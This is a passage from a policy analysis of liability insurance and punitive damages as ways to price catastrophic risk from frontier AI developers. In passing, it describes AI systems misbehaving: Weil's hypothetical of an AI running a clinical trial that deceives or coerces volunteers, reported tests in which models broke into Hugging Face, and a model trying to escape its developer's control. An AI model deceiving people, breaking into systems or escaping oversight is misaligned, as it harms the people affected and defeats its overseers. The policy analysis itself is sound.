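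The insurer would have about a quarter as much to lose from misjudging the developer, so it would have less reason to pay for its own tests. A deductible based on premiums suits a large insurer with many other clients much better than a small specialist.

In 2024 Trout proposed copying the nuclear cap instead. Developers alone would be liable for AI catastrophes, whether or not they had been careless, up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves. He doubted that a limit much higher than $200 billion would make them more careful, and thought it would only make them scale back their activity. Because $200 billion is 400 times the $500 million of cover that he expects insurers to sell, the cap would hardly affect private premiums. The developer's own assets would cover losses between those two amounts until they ran out, and nobody would quote a price for that risk.

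### A fee set by survey

Trout proposed that the state sell insurance for losses that no insurer would cover. Developers would have to pay a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and a yearly survey of experts would supply the probabilities. Developers would take part in the survey, but most respondents would be independent.

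To get honest answers, the agency would pay respondents according to a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 30 per cent of the experts put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 100, but the average prediction was that 20 per cent would. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio:

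ln(30 ÷ 20) = 0.41 for that answer, and ln(70 ÷ 80) = −0.13 for the other

People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do, and the rule relies on this. Each expert's best guess at the surprisingly popular answer is therefore the one they believe, but only if they expect most of the others to be honest too.

A developer would have a reason to understate the risk to reduce its fee. Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, or paying so much for good scores that lying costs more than it saves. He would also fine developers heavily for colluding. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

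This would put a price on the part of the curve that a free guarantee leaves without one, and developers could contribute what they know without revealing how their models work. But unlike with an insurance premium, nobody who sets this price loses money if the disaster happens. The rule compares experts with one another and never with events, so a mistake that most of them share would go unpenalized and might even earn a good score.

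Trout also recommends basing the fee on the amount of computation in the training run, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the fee depended only on this, two developers with equally large runs would pay the same even if their precautions differed, much as the nuclear fee depended only on a plant's power. Individual fees, which he also mentions, would avoid this, but the survey would then have to ask about each company. An outsider could use the result as a fairly well-designed expert forecast, but it would be a weaker check on the developers than a premium from an insurer that had done its own tests and risked its own capital.

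### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other developers, rather than the government, would have to pay the excess. He takes the idea from the state funds that pay the claims of failed insurers. Reactor owners pay equal shares, but a formula would set each developer's share according to its riskiness, using inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI.

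With so few developers, the shares could be very large. If a developer with $5 billion owed $50 billion, and four others split the remaining $45 billion equally, each of the four would owe more than $11 billion because of a company it doesn't control. That is a much stronger reason to watch a rival than a reactor owner has, and Friedman thinks it would lead developers to share safety tools and agree to outside audits. He suggests an exemption from competition law so that they could do this without legal risk. But an AI catastrophe might also wipe out much of the value of these companies just when they had to pay for it.

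The formula would divide a bill rather than set a price, and each developer's share would depend more on its size than on how careful it is. Prices might appear indirectly, since Friedman expects developers to protect themselves through a mutual with contributions scaled to risk. If a developer also bought outside insurance against having to pay for its rivals, the premium would reflect how risky the insurer considered those rivals. But that premium would cover several companies at once, none of which would have submitted an application to the insurer.

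Friedman would normally make the responsible developer pay everything it could before the others paid anything, so that sharing the cost didn't encourage recklessness. He allows that it might sometimes be better to keep the company in business, for instance if it was close to a safety breakthrough. If the others had to pay sooner, each developer's premium would leave out the part of its risk that its rivals covered.

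### Guarantee or no guarantee

Terrorism insurance is the best evidence that a government guarantee can create prices. Insurers had excluded the risk, and they covered it again once there was a federal guarantee and a requirement to offer cover. Even if a price reflects only a fifth of a loss, an outsider can learn more from it than from a refusal to insure.

Frontier AI is in a different position if Trout is right that a few insurers would sell several hundred million dollars of cover without government help. A guarantee that began at $100 million would then replace prices that the market could provide. One that began at $500 million would replace little or nothing that insurers sell today, but it might still prevent new prices from appearing. The catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers describes would cover large losses for a yearly payment of 10 per cent or more, and no developer would pay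 that for protection it already had from the Treasury.

People may expect a government guarantee even when no formal one exists. Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or let an essential industry fail. Less than two weeks after the September 2001 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they already carried. Insurers that expect similar treatment for AI may already charge less for the largest losses than the risk alone would justify.

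Guarantees are also hard to end. Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act to last ten years, until the nuclear industry was established, but it now runs to 2065. Trout recommends an expiry date, or terms that steadily move more of the risk back to the industry. Several renewals of TRIA did some of this by increasing insurers' share of the losses.

Insurers could keep a share of AI losses, as they keep one-fifth under TRIA, without TRIA's deductible. Suppose the government covered the $10 billion above the first $500 million, but private insurers had to keep 5 per cent of that layer. In the example at the start of this section, the layer's expected loss is $12.5 million a year, so the expected loss on the insurers' share is $625,000. If the $20 billion disaster became ten times as likely, that figure would rise about eightfold, to $5.1 million, while the expected loss on the first $500 million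 would less than double. Insurers would have to risk another $500 million, on top of the $500 million Trout expects them to offer, unless they covered less of the first $500 million in losses.

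## Which AI harms would a premium leave out?

Insurers that keep a share of a very large loss have a reason to price it, but only if it would lead to a claim their policies cover, and many AI harms never would.

### From harm to payout

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier developer's model to shut down a chain of hospitals. Patients die, and the hospitals and their suppliers lose months of income. The total harm is $2 billion, and the developer's liability policy has a $500 million limit. The table traces how much of this harm reaches the insurer. All figures are invented.

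| What has to happen | Chance, or share of the harm | Average payout left |
|---|---|---|
| A court finds that the developer had a duty to protect the victims | 0.4 | $800 million |
| The victims prove fault and causation | 0.5 | $400 million |
| The law compensates the kind of loss they suffered | 0.5 | $200 million |
| No exclusion in the policy applies | 0.6 | $120 million |
| The damages fall within the limit | 0.5 | $60 million |
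| Victims, courts and insurer can still sue, judge and pay | 1 | $60 million |

The insurer pays the full $500 million after 12 per cent of such attacks (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) and nothing after the rest, so on average it pays 3 per cent of the harm. If it puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 200, the expected harm is $10 million a year, but its own expected loss is only $300,000. An outsider who removed the loading from the premium exactly would find a yearly chance of a payout of about 1 in 1,700, and would need to know the 12 per cent figure to work out the 1-in-200 chance of an attack.

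Nobody knows what share of attacks insurers would pay for under a real policy. If the chances that a legal duty existed, that there was enough proof and that no exclusion applied were each 0.8, insurers would pay after 51 per cent of attacks. If each chance were half the value in the table, they would pay after 1.5 per cent. The same premium could therefore be consistent with a yearly chance of attack anywhere from about 1 in 850 to 1 in 25.

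The chance that a lawsuit succeeds and the chance that the insurer pays also depend on each other. Evidence that a developer knew what its model would do makes the lawsuit easier to win, but it may also let the insurer refuse to pay. Insurers have long declined to cover harm that clients cause on purpose, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the limits of private insurance for AI.

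### Where each kind of harm drops out

When a criminal misuses a model, the victims may be unable to prove that its developer was negligent. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil explains that a negligence claim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Courts are unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built its model at all, just as they ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. The developer can also argue that the criminal caused the harm. Some American states make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, so if a jury blamed the gang for 90 per cent of the hospital attack, the developer might owe only 10 per cent of the damages.

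Product liability law, which deals with defective goods, applies only to commercial sellers. OpenAI was testing its models, not selling them, when they broke into Hugging Face.

An attack with biological or chemical weapons would be a third party's crime, and the developer's policy would probably exclude it. The policy may exclude such weapons by name, or the insurer may argue that their use was a war-like act, which Trout thinks developers' policies almost certainly exclude. State-backed attacks on power or water systems could fall under both that exclusion and the one for failures of critical infrastructure. If the insurer has to prove that a government was behind an attack, the premium will partly reflect how often the insurer expects to do so. Bloomberg Law advises companies to worry more about long-standing exclusions, such as those for data or professional services, than about the new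 ones that mention AI.

A premium can also leave out a loss even when someone is at fault. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The European Union's new product liability directive will make companies that sell agents under their own brand liable for injuries, even without fault, but not for lost money. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the hospitals in the example would have to rely on other law for their lost income. Weil says American awards for deaths mostly ignore what a life was worth to the person who lost it, and tend to be lower than the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use.

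Some harm is large in total but small for each victim. If a faulty model cost 100 million people $20 each, the harm would total $2 billion, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $20. A class action, in which many victims sue together, might recover part of it. Harm can also reach people through other companies. Weil argues in an essay for the Institute for Law & AI that if one developer's release pushes its rivals to cut corners, it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first developer liable for the resulting harm.

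Near misses that hurt nobody produce no claims at all, which is a serious gap, because they are among the best evidence of danger.

Human extinction and the collapse of society pass none of the money through. Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable", and includes events that courts could handle but nobody could pay for, such as a million deaths. The amounts are enormous even at tiny probabilities. At $10 million per life, a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected harm of:

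8,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $80 billion a year

The insurer's expected loss from the same extinction risk is zero, so the premium doesn't depend on the value placed on each life. Few people would accept $10 million per life as a full measure of the loss, but changing that figure would leave the premium the same. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. If he is right, even a perfectly interpreted premium would account for less than half of the expected harm.

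### The same model under different laws

A legislature can change the premium by limiting developers' liability, without making any model safer or more dangerous. For example, Illinois's proposed Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, SB 3444, would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The developer would also have to publish safety and transparency reports. A critical harm would be an event that killed or badly injured at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon made with AI's help, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Weil told Fortune (2026) that developers would get "near total protection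 from liability" in return for a very weak requirement.

The bill would remove from the premium almost exactly the risks that a second estimate is meant to measure. A developer that published its reports would remain liable for harm it caused on purpose, which insurers usually refuse to cover, and for harm it caused recklessly. If the shield cut the developer's chance of being liable in the hospital example from 0.4 to 0.04, the insurer's expected loss would fall from $300,000 to $30,000 a year, even though criminals would be just as able to use the model.

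Strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, has the opposite effect. American courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil thinks they could extend it to training and deploying some AI models but probably won't. If it raised the chance of a duty to 0.8 and the chance of proof to 0.9, the expected loss in the example would be $1.08 million, 36 times as much as under the shield.

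Europe is moving in this direction. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect and a causal link but not fault, and judges may presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence. The directive also removes existing caps on liability (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). Italy has gone further. Since 30 September, its courts have been able to presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, and victims can sue the liability insurer directly (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*).

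Liability law may change further. Members of the European Parliament disagree over whether to revive separate AI liability rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). In Washington, a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). Anyone comparing a developer's premiums from year to year would need to know which of these proposals had become law, and how likely the insurer thought each was to pass when it set the earlier premium.

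Strict liability would make premiums a fuller measure of harm. However, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that it would duplicate cover that people already have and raise total insurance costs, possibly by more than the added safety is worth to potential victims. Strict liability would also do nothing for harms that no court can compensate.

### Weil's remedy

Weil wants courts to charge AI developers for expected harm that no later lawsuit could recover. When a model injures someone in an incident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay ordinary damages for the injury, plus punitive damages (sums beyond the victim's loss, usually meant to punish) for the catastrophe it risked. Insurers that covered these awards would then have to price catastrophes that they would never pay for directly.

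In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking a risky drug, and some fall ill. The system has shown that it will ignore its makers' intentions, but in a way that leaves people able to sue. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil's essay on the method, gives a formula for each victim's punitive award:

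S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm, at deployment, from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total expected ordinary damages from the system. EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries. EP is 1 if halving the chance of the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only 10 per cent.

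Suppose the system injures 200 people, each with $500,000 in damages, for a total of $100 million. Experts persuade the jury that deploying it carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, N is $1 billion. If every injury is equally related to the larger risk, each victim gets $5 million in punitive damages on top of the $500,000.

The result depends on how the court measures CT. Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. If the trial had only a 10 per cent chance of injuring anyone, the expected ordinary damages were $10 million. The formula then gives each victim $50 million, or $10 billion in all, and the developer would pay $1 billion on average, which matches the risk it took. If the court used the actual damages of $100 million instead, the developer would pay $1 billion only one time in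 ten, which averages a tenth of the risk.

The correct version produces awards that may be too big to insure. In 2024 Weil thought the largest insurance policies were around $10 billion, well above the $500 million Trout expects for frontier AI. Weil would start with a low estimate of what is insurable and raise it if developers showed they had more cover. For a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction, N is $80 billion before any adjustment for the chance that nobody is ever injured. The remedy therefore works best for catastrophic risks that are moderate in size or extremely unlikely.

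### What a jury would have to estimate

Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR estimate N by listing ways the model could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model was capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. The total expected harm would be a minimum, because the evaluators will have missed some possibilities. They would have to judge what the developer should have known when it deployed the model, without hindsight.

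Trout doubts that courts can do this well. He expects erratic estimates that ignore much of the available information, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. Weil replies that individual juries can be wrong as long as their errors average out, because what matters is the damages a developer expects to pay. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more predictable rule, in which a fixed formula would increase damages according to how many warning signs on a checklist were present. An insurer could price that more easily, but Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and that judging the warning signs would still take discretion.

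Systematic error is the larger worry for someone who wants a second estimate. An insurer would be pricing what juries will believe about the chance of catastrophe, and would lose nothing if the juries were wrong. If every expert witness relied on the same evaluations as the developer's system card, the developer's mistakes would influence the verdicts and therefore the premium.

Some dangers might also never cause smaller harms first. Weil accepts that his remedy fails for a risk that gives no warning, and that developers might learn to prevent the embarrassing small harms without reducing the catastrophic risk. Premiums would then fall while that risk stayed the same.

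### Can anyone insure the award?

American law would have to change first. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court limits the awards under the Due Process Clause. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to drop the malice or recklessness requirement on their own, though state legislatures could. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, also recommends expanding punitive damages to address uninsurable catastrophes. Many states also cap the awards. In Texas the usual cap is twice the victim's economic losses plus up to $750,000, according to TransRe's *Punitive Damages, Extra Contractual Obligations, and Losses In Excess of Policy Limits* (2023). If all of a trial victim's $500,000 were economic losses, the cap would cut the $5 million award to $1 million.

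Insurers may also be unable to cover what remains. The insurance broker WTW (2021) counted at least 26 states that let companies insure punitive damages awarded for their own conduct, but California, New York, Florida and Illinois do not. California's rule matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. Courts that refuse to enforce such cover usually reason that an insured defendant escapes the punishment. Tom Baker's *Reconsidering Insurance for Punitive Damages* re-examines that view. The objection is weaker for Weil's awards, which are meant to charge for a risk, so a legislature that adopted them could sensibly allow insurance too. Without insurance, a developer would still have a reason to be careful, but no insurer would price the risk.

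Companies have found ways around the bans on insuring punitive damages. A policy can name a more favourable state's law if the client has a connection to that state. Some companies buy a separate policy, often in Bermuda, known as a puni-wrap, which pays only after a final judgment with no appeals left. Since about 95 per cent of claims settle before a verdict, TransRe says these policies almost never pay. Their premiums would therefore contain very little information about catastrophes.

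Settlements may bring more of the catastrophic risk into the ordinary premium. A developer facing a possible $1 billion punitive award would pay more to avoid a trial, and TransRe notes that the whole settlement then counts as ordinary damages, which insurers can cover in every state. The cost of that risk would be mixed with the cost of everything else that makes defendants fear juries.

A premium would still leave out near misses. Courts award punitive damages only on top of compensation, so an insurer would pay nothing if a model tried to escape its developer's control and failed without injuring anyone.

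## What kind of mandate would produce premiums usable as evidence?

Trout sketches two laws that would make AI companies carry liability insurance, a broad one that he expects to work badly and a narrow one that he recommends. He judges them by how much harm they would prevent. A law could prevent much harm and still produce premiums that outsiders can't interpret, so the two laws need a separate comparison as sources of evidence.

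### A broad law and a narrow one

The broad law would apply to many AI developers and to companies that build products on their models. They would have to insure against a wide range of harms, with limits of about $100 million. Insurers could exclude catastrophes, and a company could buy the policy from its own captive insurer. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business, some to underprice it, and most to wait for claims instead of studying the risk beforehand.

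This law would produce many prices from insurers with no ties to the developers. After a few years, outsiders could compare premiums with claims across hundreds of policies and learn how much insurers usually add for AI risks. But the prices would mostly cover ordinary mistakes, and the price of a policy that excludes catastrophes contains no information about catastrophic risk. Trout also expects the largest companies to use captives, so some of the developers that matter most would have no outside price.

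The narrow law would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would have to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and accidents caused by large numbers of AI agents. Insurers could not exclude these events. Cover from captive insurers would not count, and the insurer would need an AM Best rating of A or better.

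Most of these rules would also make the price better evidence. Naming the catastrophes separates their price from the price of everyday lawsuits, and the ban on exclusions removes one of the gaps between harm and payout. Without captives, someone other than the developer has to set the price. The rating rule keeps out the financially weak insurers that are most likely to underprice.

The high limit makes the premium reflect larger losses, but it also makes the cost of capital a bigger share of the premium. Suppose a specialised insurer covers five developers for $2 billion each, and its investors want 8 per cent a year on the money it holds in reserve. If it assumes that only one developer could have a catastrophe at a time, it can reserve $2 billion, which costs $32 million a year per developer. If one shared fault could strike all five, it needs $10 billion, which costs $160 million a year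 per developer. Capital alone would then cost between 1.6 and 8 per cent of the limit each year, even if the insurer thought a catastrophe almost impossible.

### Who would set the price?

Trout expects few insurers to sell coverage with limits much above $500 million, so the narrow law would probably need a new insurer. He would encourage the developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a compulsory pool of outside insurers, called a joint underwriting association, if they didn't. He expects the pool to charge substantially more, partly because a mutual returns its surplus to its members. The premium for the same models would therefore differ substantially depending on who sold the policy.

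A mutual might well be the best judge of which developer is riskier. It would have the best access to expertise, since the developers could lend it their engineers. Under Dattani's September proposal it would also review incidents at its members, so it would learn of near misses that never lead to a claim. Trout thinks a mutual, unlike a captive, is independent enough to act as a real check because no single policyholder controls its board. That is a good answer to the worry that a developer might set its own premium. Members would also pay for each other's disasters, so they would object if a careless one got a cheap policy.

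A mutual insurer's estimate of the overall risk is harder to trust. Engineers from the same few companies will tend to overlook the same dangers, however fairly the board votes. The members would also share an interest in low premiums if regulators were going to treat high ones as an admission of danger. And they would lose much less by charging too little than the investors in an ordinary insurer would, because they would cover the shortfall with money they had saved on premiums.

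The pool would be more independent of the developers and would risk its members' own money. But it would be the only seller, so outsiders would have no other quote to compare with its price. A legislature could get more information by requiring each insurer in the pool to record its own estimate before they agreed on a price. That would help only if the members assessed the risk themselves, and an insurer carrying a twentieth of it might not bother.

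A sole insurer also has less reason to be careful. Verstein (2022), in *Changing Guards*, argues that directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers ignore even terrible corporate governance because they can recoup their losses from the same client in later years. He wants a law that forces companies to change insurers regularly, so that each insurer has only a few years to recoup. An AI insurer whose clients could never leave would find recouping even easier. Clients can't change insurers when there is only one, but a pool could at least rotate the member that leads the pricing, and the new leader would have to justify any change to the estimate.

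A combination of sellers might work better than either a mutual or a pool alone. Suppose competing insurers sell the first $300 million of catastrophe cover and a pool sells the $1.7 billion above it. If the competitors charge 8 per cent of their limit and the pool charges 12 per cent, the pool can't justify the difference by a greater chance of loss, because a loss has to use up the first layer before it reaches the second. If the pool and the competitors agree about the risk and have similar expenses, the pool's markup must be at least one and a half times the competitors'. Outsiders could therefore check the pool's monopoly price, and competition would still set the price of the cover that insurers were willing to sell.

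### What the law would have to make public

Even a well-chosen insurer could produce a premium that nobody else can interpret. An outside reader would need five things:

- A separate price for the catastrophic layer. If one premium also pays for copyright claims and chatbot errors, those will account for most of it.
- The insurer's expected loss, apart from its loading. This is the nearest thing to the insurer's real opinion, and without it the same premium fits many different probabilities.
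- The assumptions behind the expected loss, including the scenarios the insurer considered, how often it expects courts to hold the developer liable, and where its information came from. A reader who disagrees about the courts can then substitute another figure. A reader can also see whether the insurer relied on the developer's system card.
- Quotes from more than one source. Differences between them show how uncertain the estimate is, and may expose a monopolist's markup.
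- Publication at regular intervals, including refusals to insure. If only a regulator saw the figures, nobody else could check how it had used them, and refusals would probably stay secret.

Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He notes that insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators. But a probability is hard to prove false, because a catastrophe can happen even if its chance really was 1 in 1,000. A more workable rule would penalise an insurer for publishing one figure and using another to set its prices or reserves. Such a rule would be necessary, since a D&O underwriter told Baker and Griffith that his company filed one formula and used another.

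Weil's version of a mandate would also be useful to outsiders because the insurer would reassess the price of a developer's one-year policy after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights for anyone to download. Suppose the developer paying $8 million for $100 million of cover releases its model's weights, and a month later the same insurer wants $10 million a year. If expenses still take 30 per cent and capital still costs $3 million, the amount left for expected claims and uncertainty rises from $2.6 million to $4 million, or by 54 per cent. Outsiders could attribute most of that rise to the release, because the insurance market has hardly had time to change.

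### A precedent from directors' insurance

Griffith (2005), in *Uncovering a Gatekeeper*, wanted listed companies to disclose the premium, limit and retention (the part of a loss that the company pays itself) of their D&O insurance, and the insurer's name, so that outsiders could judge how well the companies were run. Griffith argued that in a well-working market the premium would reflect the insurer's opinion on that question. American investors never saw the premiums, because companies had no incentive to publish them and regulators didn't require it. Canada already had a disclosure rule, which had made Core's study possible.

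The insurance trade disliked the proposal. In a reply to a critic, Griffith (2008) recalled a broker who had left him a voicemail full of expletives. Griffith thought clients would benefit from seeing what similar companies paid, even though brokers might lose income. He had also heard that some insurers priced D&O cover according to whether the client bought a more expensive general liability policy from them. Publishing premiums would make such deals harder to defend. Similar deals could happen with AI. Insurers are competing to cover data centres and might offer a cheap catastrophe policy to win a developer's property business, in which case the low premium would not be evidence of how risky the developer's models are.

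Another objection was that disclosure would attract lawsuits. Griffith replied that lawyers already assume every listed company has D&O cover, that average settlements are well below average limits, and that companies have to reveal their insurance early in a lawsuit anyway. This reply works for an AI policy's limit, which the law would set, but not for the insurer's loss estimate. A victim's lawyer could show a jury that the developer's insurer had put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and the developer had gone ahead. Insurers and developers would then want that figure to be low or vague. A legislature could bar courts from using the estimate, but victims would lose some of their best evidence.

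Griffith expected analysts to use premiums to measure risk when valuing shares, which would lead managers to improve governance to protect the share price. Verstein's criticism suggests this might not work, since he sees little sign that insurers discipline managers. His view is compatible with Core's finding that badly governed companies paid higher premiums, because an insurer can charge more for bad management without trying to stop it.

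The United States seems to have been slow to act on the idea. Luo and Krivogorsky (2017), in *The materiality of directors' and officers' insurance information*, were still arguing for disclosure twelve years later. Griffith's list would be too short for frontier AI. Analysts could work out what a high premium usually meant when there were thousands of listed companies and frequent lawsuits, but with only half a dozen AI developers they would need the insurer's own loss estimate.

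### A developer's 1 in 10,000 against a premium

Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and pays $8 million for $100 million of cover. If 30 per cent of the premium goes to expenses and the rest is 1.75 to 11 times the expected loss, as in the surveys by Kunreuther and colleagues, the premium implies a chance of between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 200.

A regulator would first have to check that the developer's risk estimate and the one implied by the premium cover the same events. If the developer counted only disasters caused by a model acting on its own, and the policy also pays when criminals misuse the model, the two estimates could differ and both be right. Adjusting the premium-based estimate to include catastrophes that would never lead to a claim would widen the gap.

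Loading could account for the gap only if almost all of the premium paid for capital, because at a probability of 1 in 10,000 the premium after expenses would be 560 times the expected loss. That is possible, because a premium sets a much firmer upper limit than lower limit on the insurer's estimate of the risk. A low premium is therefore better evidence against a high estimate than a high premium is against a low one.

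The insurer's published loss estimate would settle whether the two really disagree. Say it is 1 in 100. The regulator could then ask each side to divide its figure by type of disaster:

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Developer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by an AI agent | 0.002% | 0.8% |
| Biological weapon | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| Total | 0.01% | 1% |

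In this hypothetical case, about four-fifths of the gap concerns cyberattacks. The regulator could examine that part directly, using the developer's record of incidents and new tests of its containment.

It could also combine the two estimates. If it trusts both equally and their errors are independent, the average (on a logarithmic scale) is 1 in 1,000. Giving the developer's estimate four times the weight makes the average about 1 in 4,000, which is two and a half times the developer's figure. But if the insurer had relied on the developer's documents, it would have little reason to adjust the developer's figure.

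Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would do little to show which estimate is right. If five developers each had a 1-in-100 chance per year of causing one, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 61 per cent. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance, it would be 99.5 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the developer's lower figure by less than two to one.

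The regulator could reasonably conclude that a well-informed company with money at stake does not accept the developer's figure, and make the developer explain the difference. The disagreement would not show that the developer had lied or that the true chance was 1 in 100. If a rule required outside testing whenever a serious estimate exceeded 1 in 1,000, the insurer's estimate would trigger it, whichever company was right. Stopping a release would need stronger evidence, because the insurer may have set its estimate high out of caution.

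### What legislators have proposed

The idea of requiring frontier developers to carry insurance seems to come mainly from researchers such as Trout, Weil and Stetler. The prominent American bills of 2026 rely on audits. Weil wrote in July that connecting verification to insurance would take only an amendment to the FRONTIER Act, which implies that the bill did not yet do so. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes other federal plans to require shutdown mechanisms, develop standards for controlling AI agents and ban "superintelligence", but no duty to insure. Anthropic's draft bill would rely on independent evaluators whom the AI companies might pay, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Weil criticises a similar arrangement.

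States have taken a similar approach. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists enacted laws that include Illinois and New York safety and transparency acts for developers, and a Virginia measure on independent verification. Weil reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme that may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court. Insurers would expect certified developers to pay less in damages, so those developers' premiums could fall even if their models were no safer.

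Other proposals would affect premiums by changing liability. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for critical harms, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*). In Congress, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking by agents they knew, or should have known, were capable of it (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Insurers would then have more reason to charge for break-ins like those of summer 2026, even without an insurance mandate.

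An insurance mandate might have to start in a single state. CSIS notes that Massachusetts was the first to require car insurance, in 1927, and every state except New Hampshire eventually followed. But Reuters reported in September that Senate negotiators were considering a ban on states enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Depending on its wording, the ban could block a state insurance mandate. President Trump has suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

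CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, coordination between state and federal regulators, licensed verifiers, and preparations for a federal backstop, but not mandatory insurance. Despite its modest cost, the database might make premiums more useful as evidence, since insurers could learn about incidents without relying on the developers they insure.

### The case against a mandate

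Insurance can make its buyers less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout accepts that a higher limit makes this worse, but he thinks a good insurer can more than offset it through inspections and conditions. If he is wrong, a $2 billion mandate would increase the risk it was meant to measure.

A mandate can also become a ban if no insurer will sell the required cover. CSIS notes that from 2012 the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying tankers the insurance they needed to enter most ports. Trout thinks halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory", so he wants a mutual or a pool ready to sell the cover. Weil says the system is working if a developer can't afford the premium for what it is doing. That is reasonable if the premium is roughly right, but an insurer with no rivals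 might set it far too high.

Some critics object to giving insurers this much power over public safety. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and need to consider only their own losses, but adds that legislation has often been impossible to pass or out of date by the time it passed. Trout worries that private oversight could stop governments from building their own expertise. He is less concerned that insurers would lobby to limit liability, and cites a study of past American liability reforms that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence. If such lobbying succeeded, premiums would fall without any change in the models.

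The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* raises a more basic objection, that insurance assumes someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is impossible if the harm is existential. It therefore calls for licensing, testing before deployment and legal authority to stop a developer. Weil partly agrees, since he wants public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums leave out. A licensing authority would still need some estimate of the risk before deciding, and could use a published premium for the smaller catastrophes that insurers can pay for.
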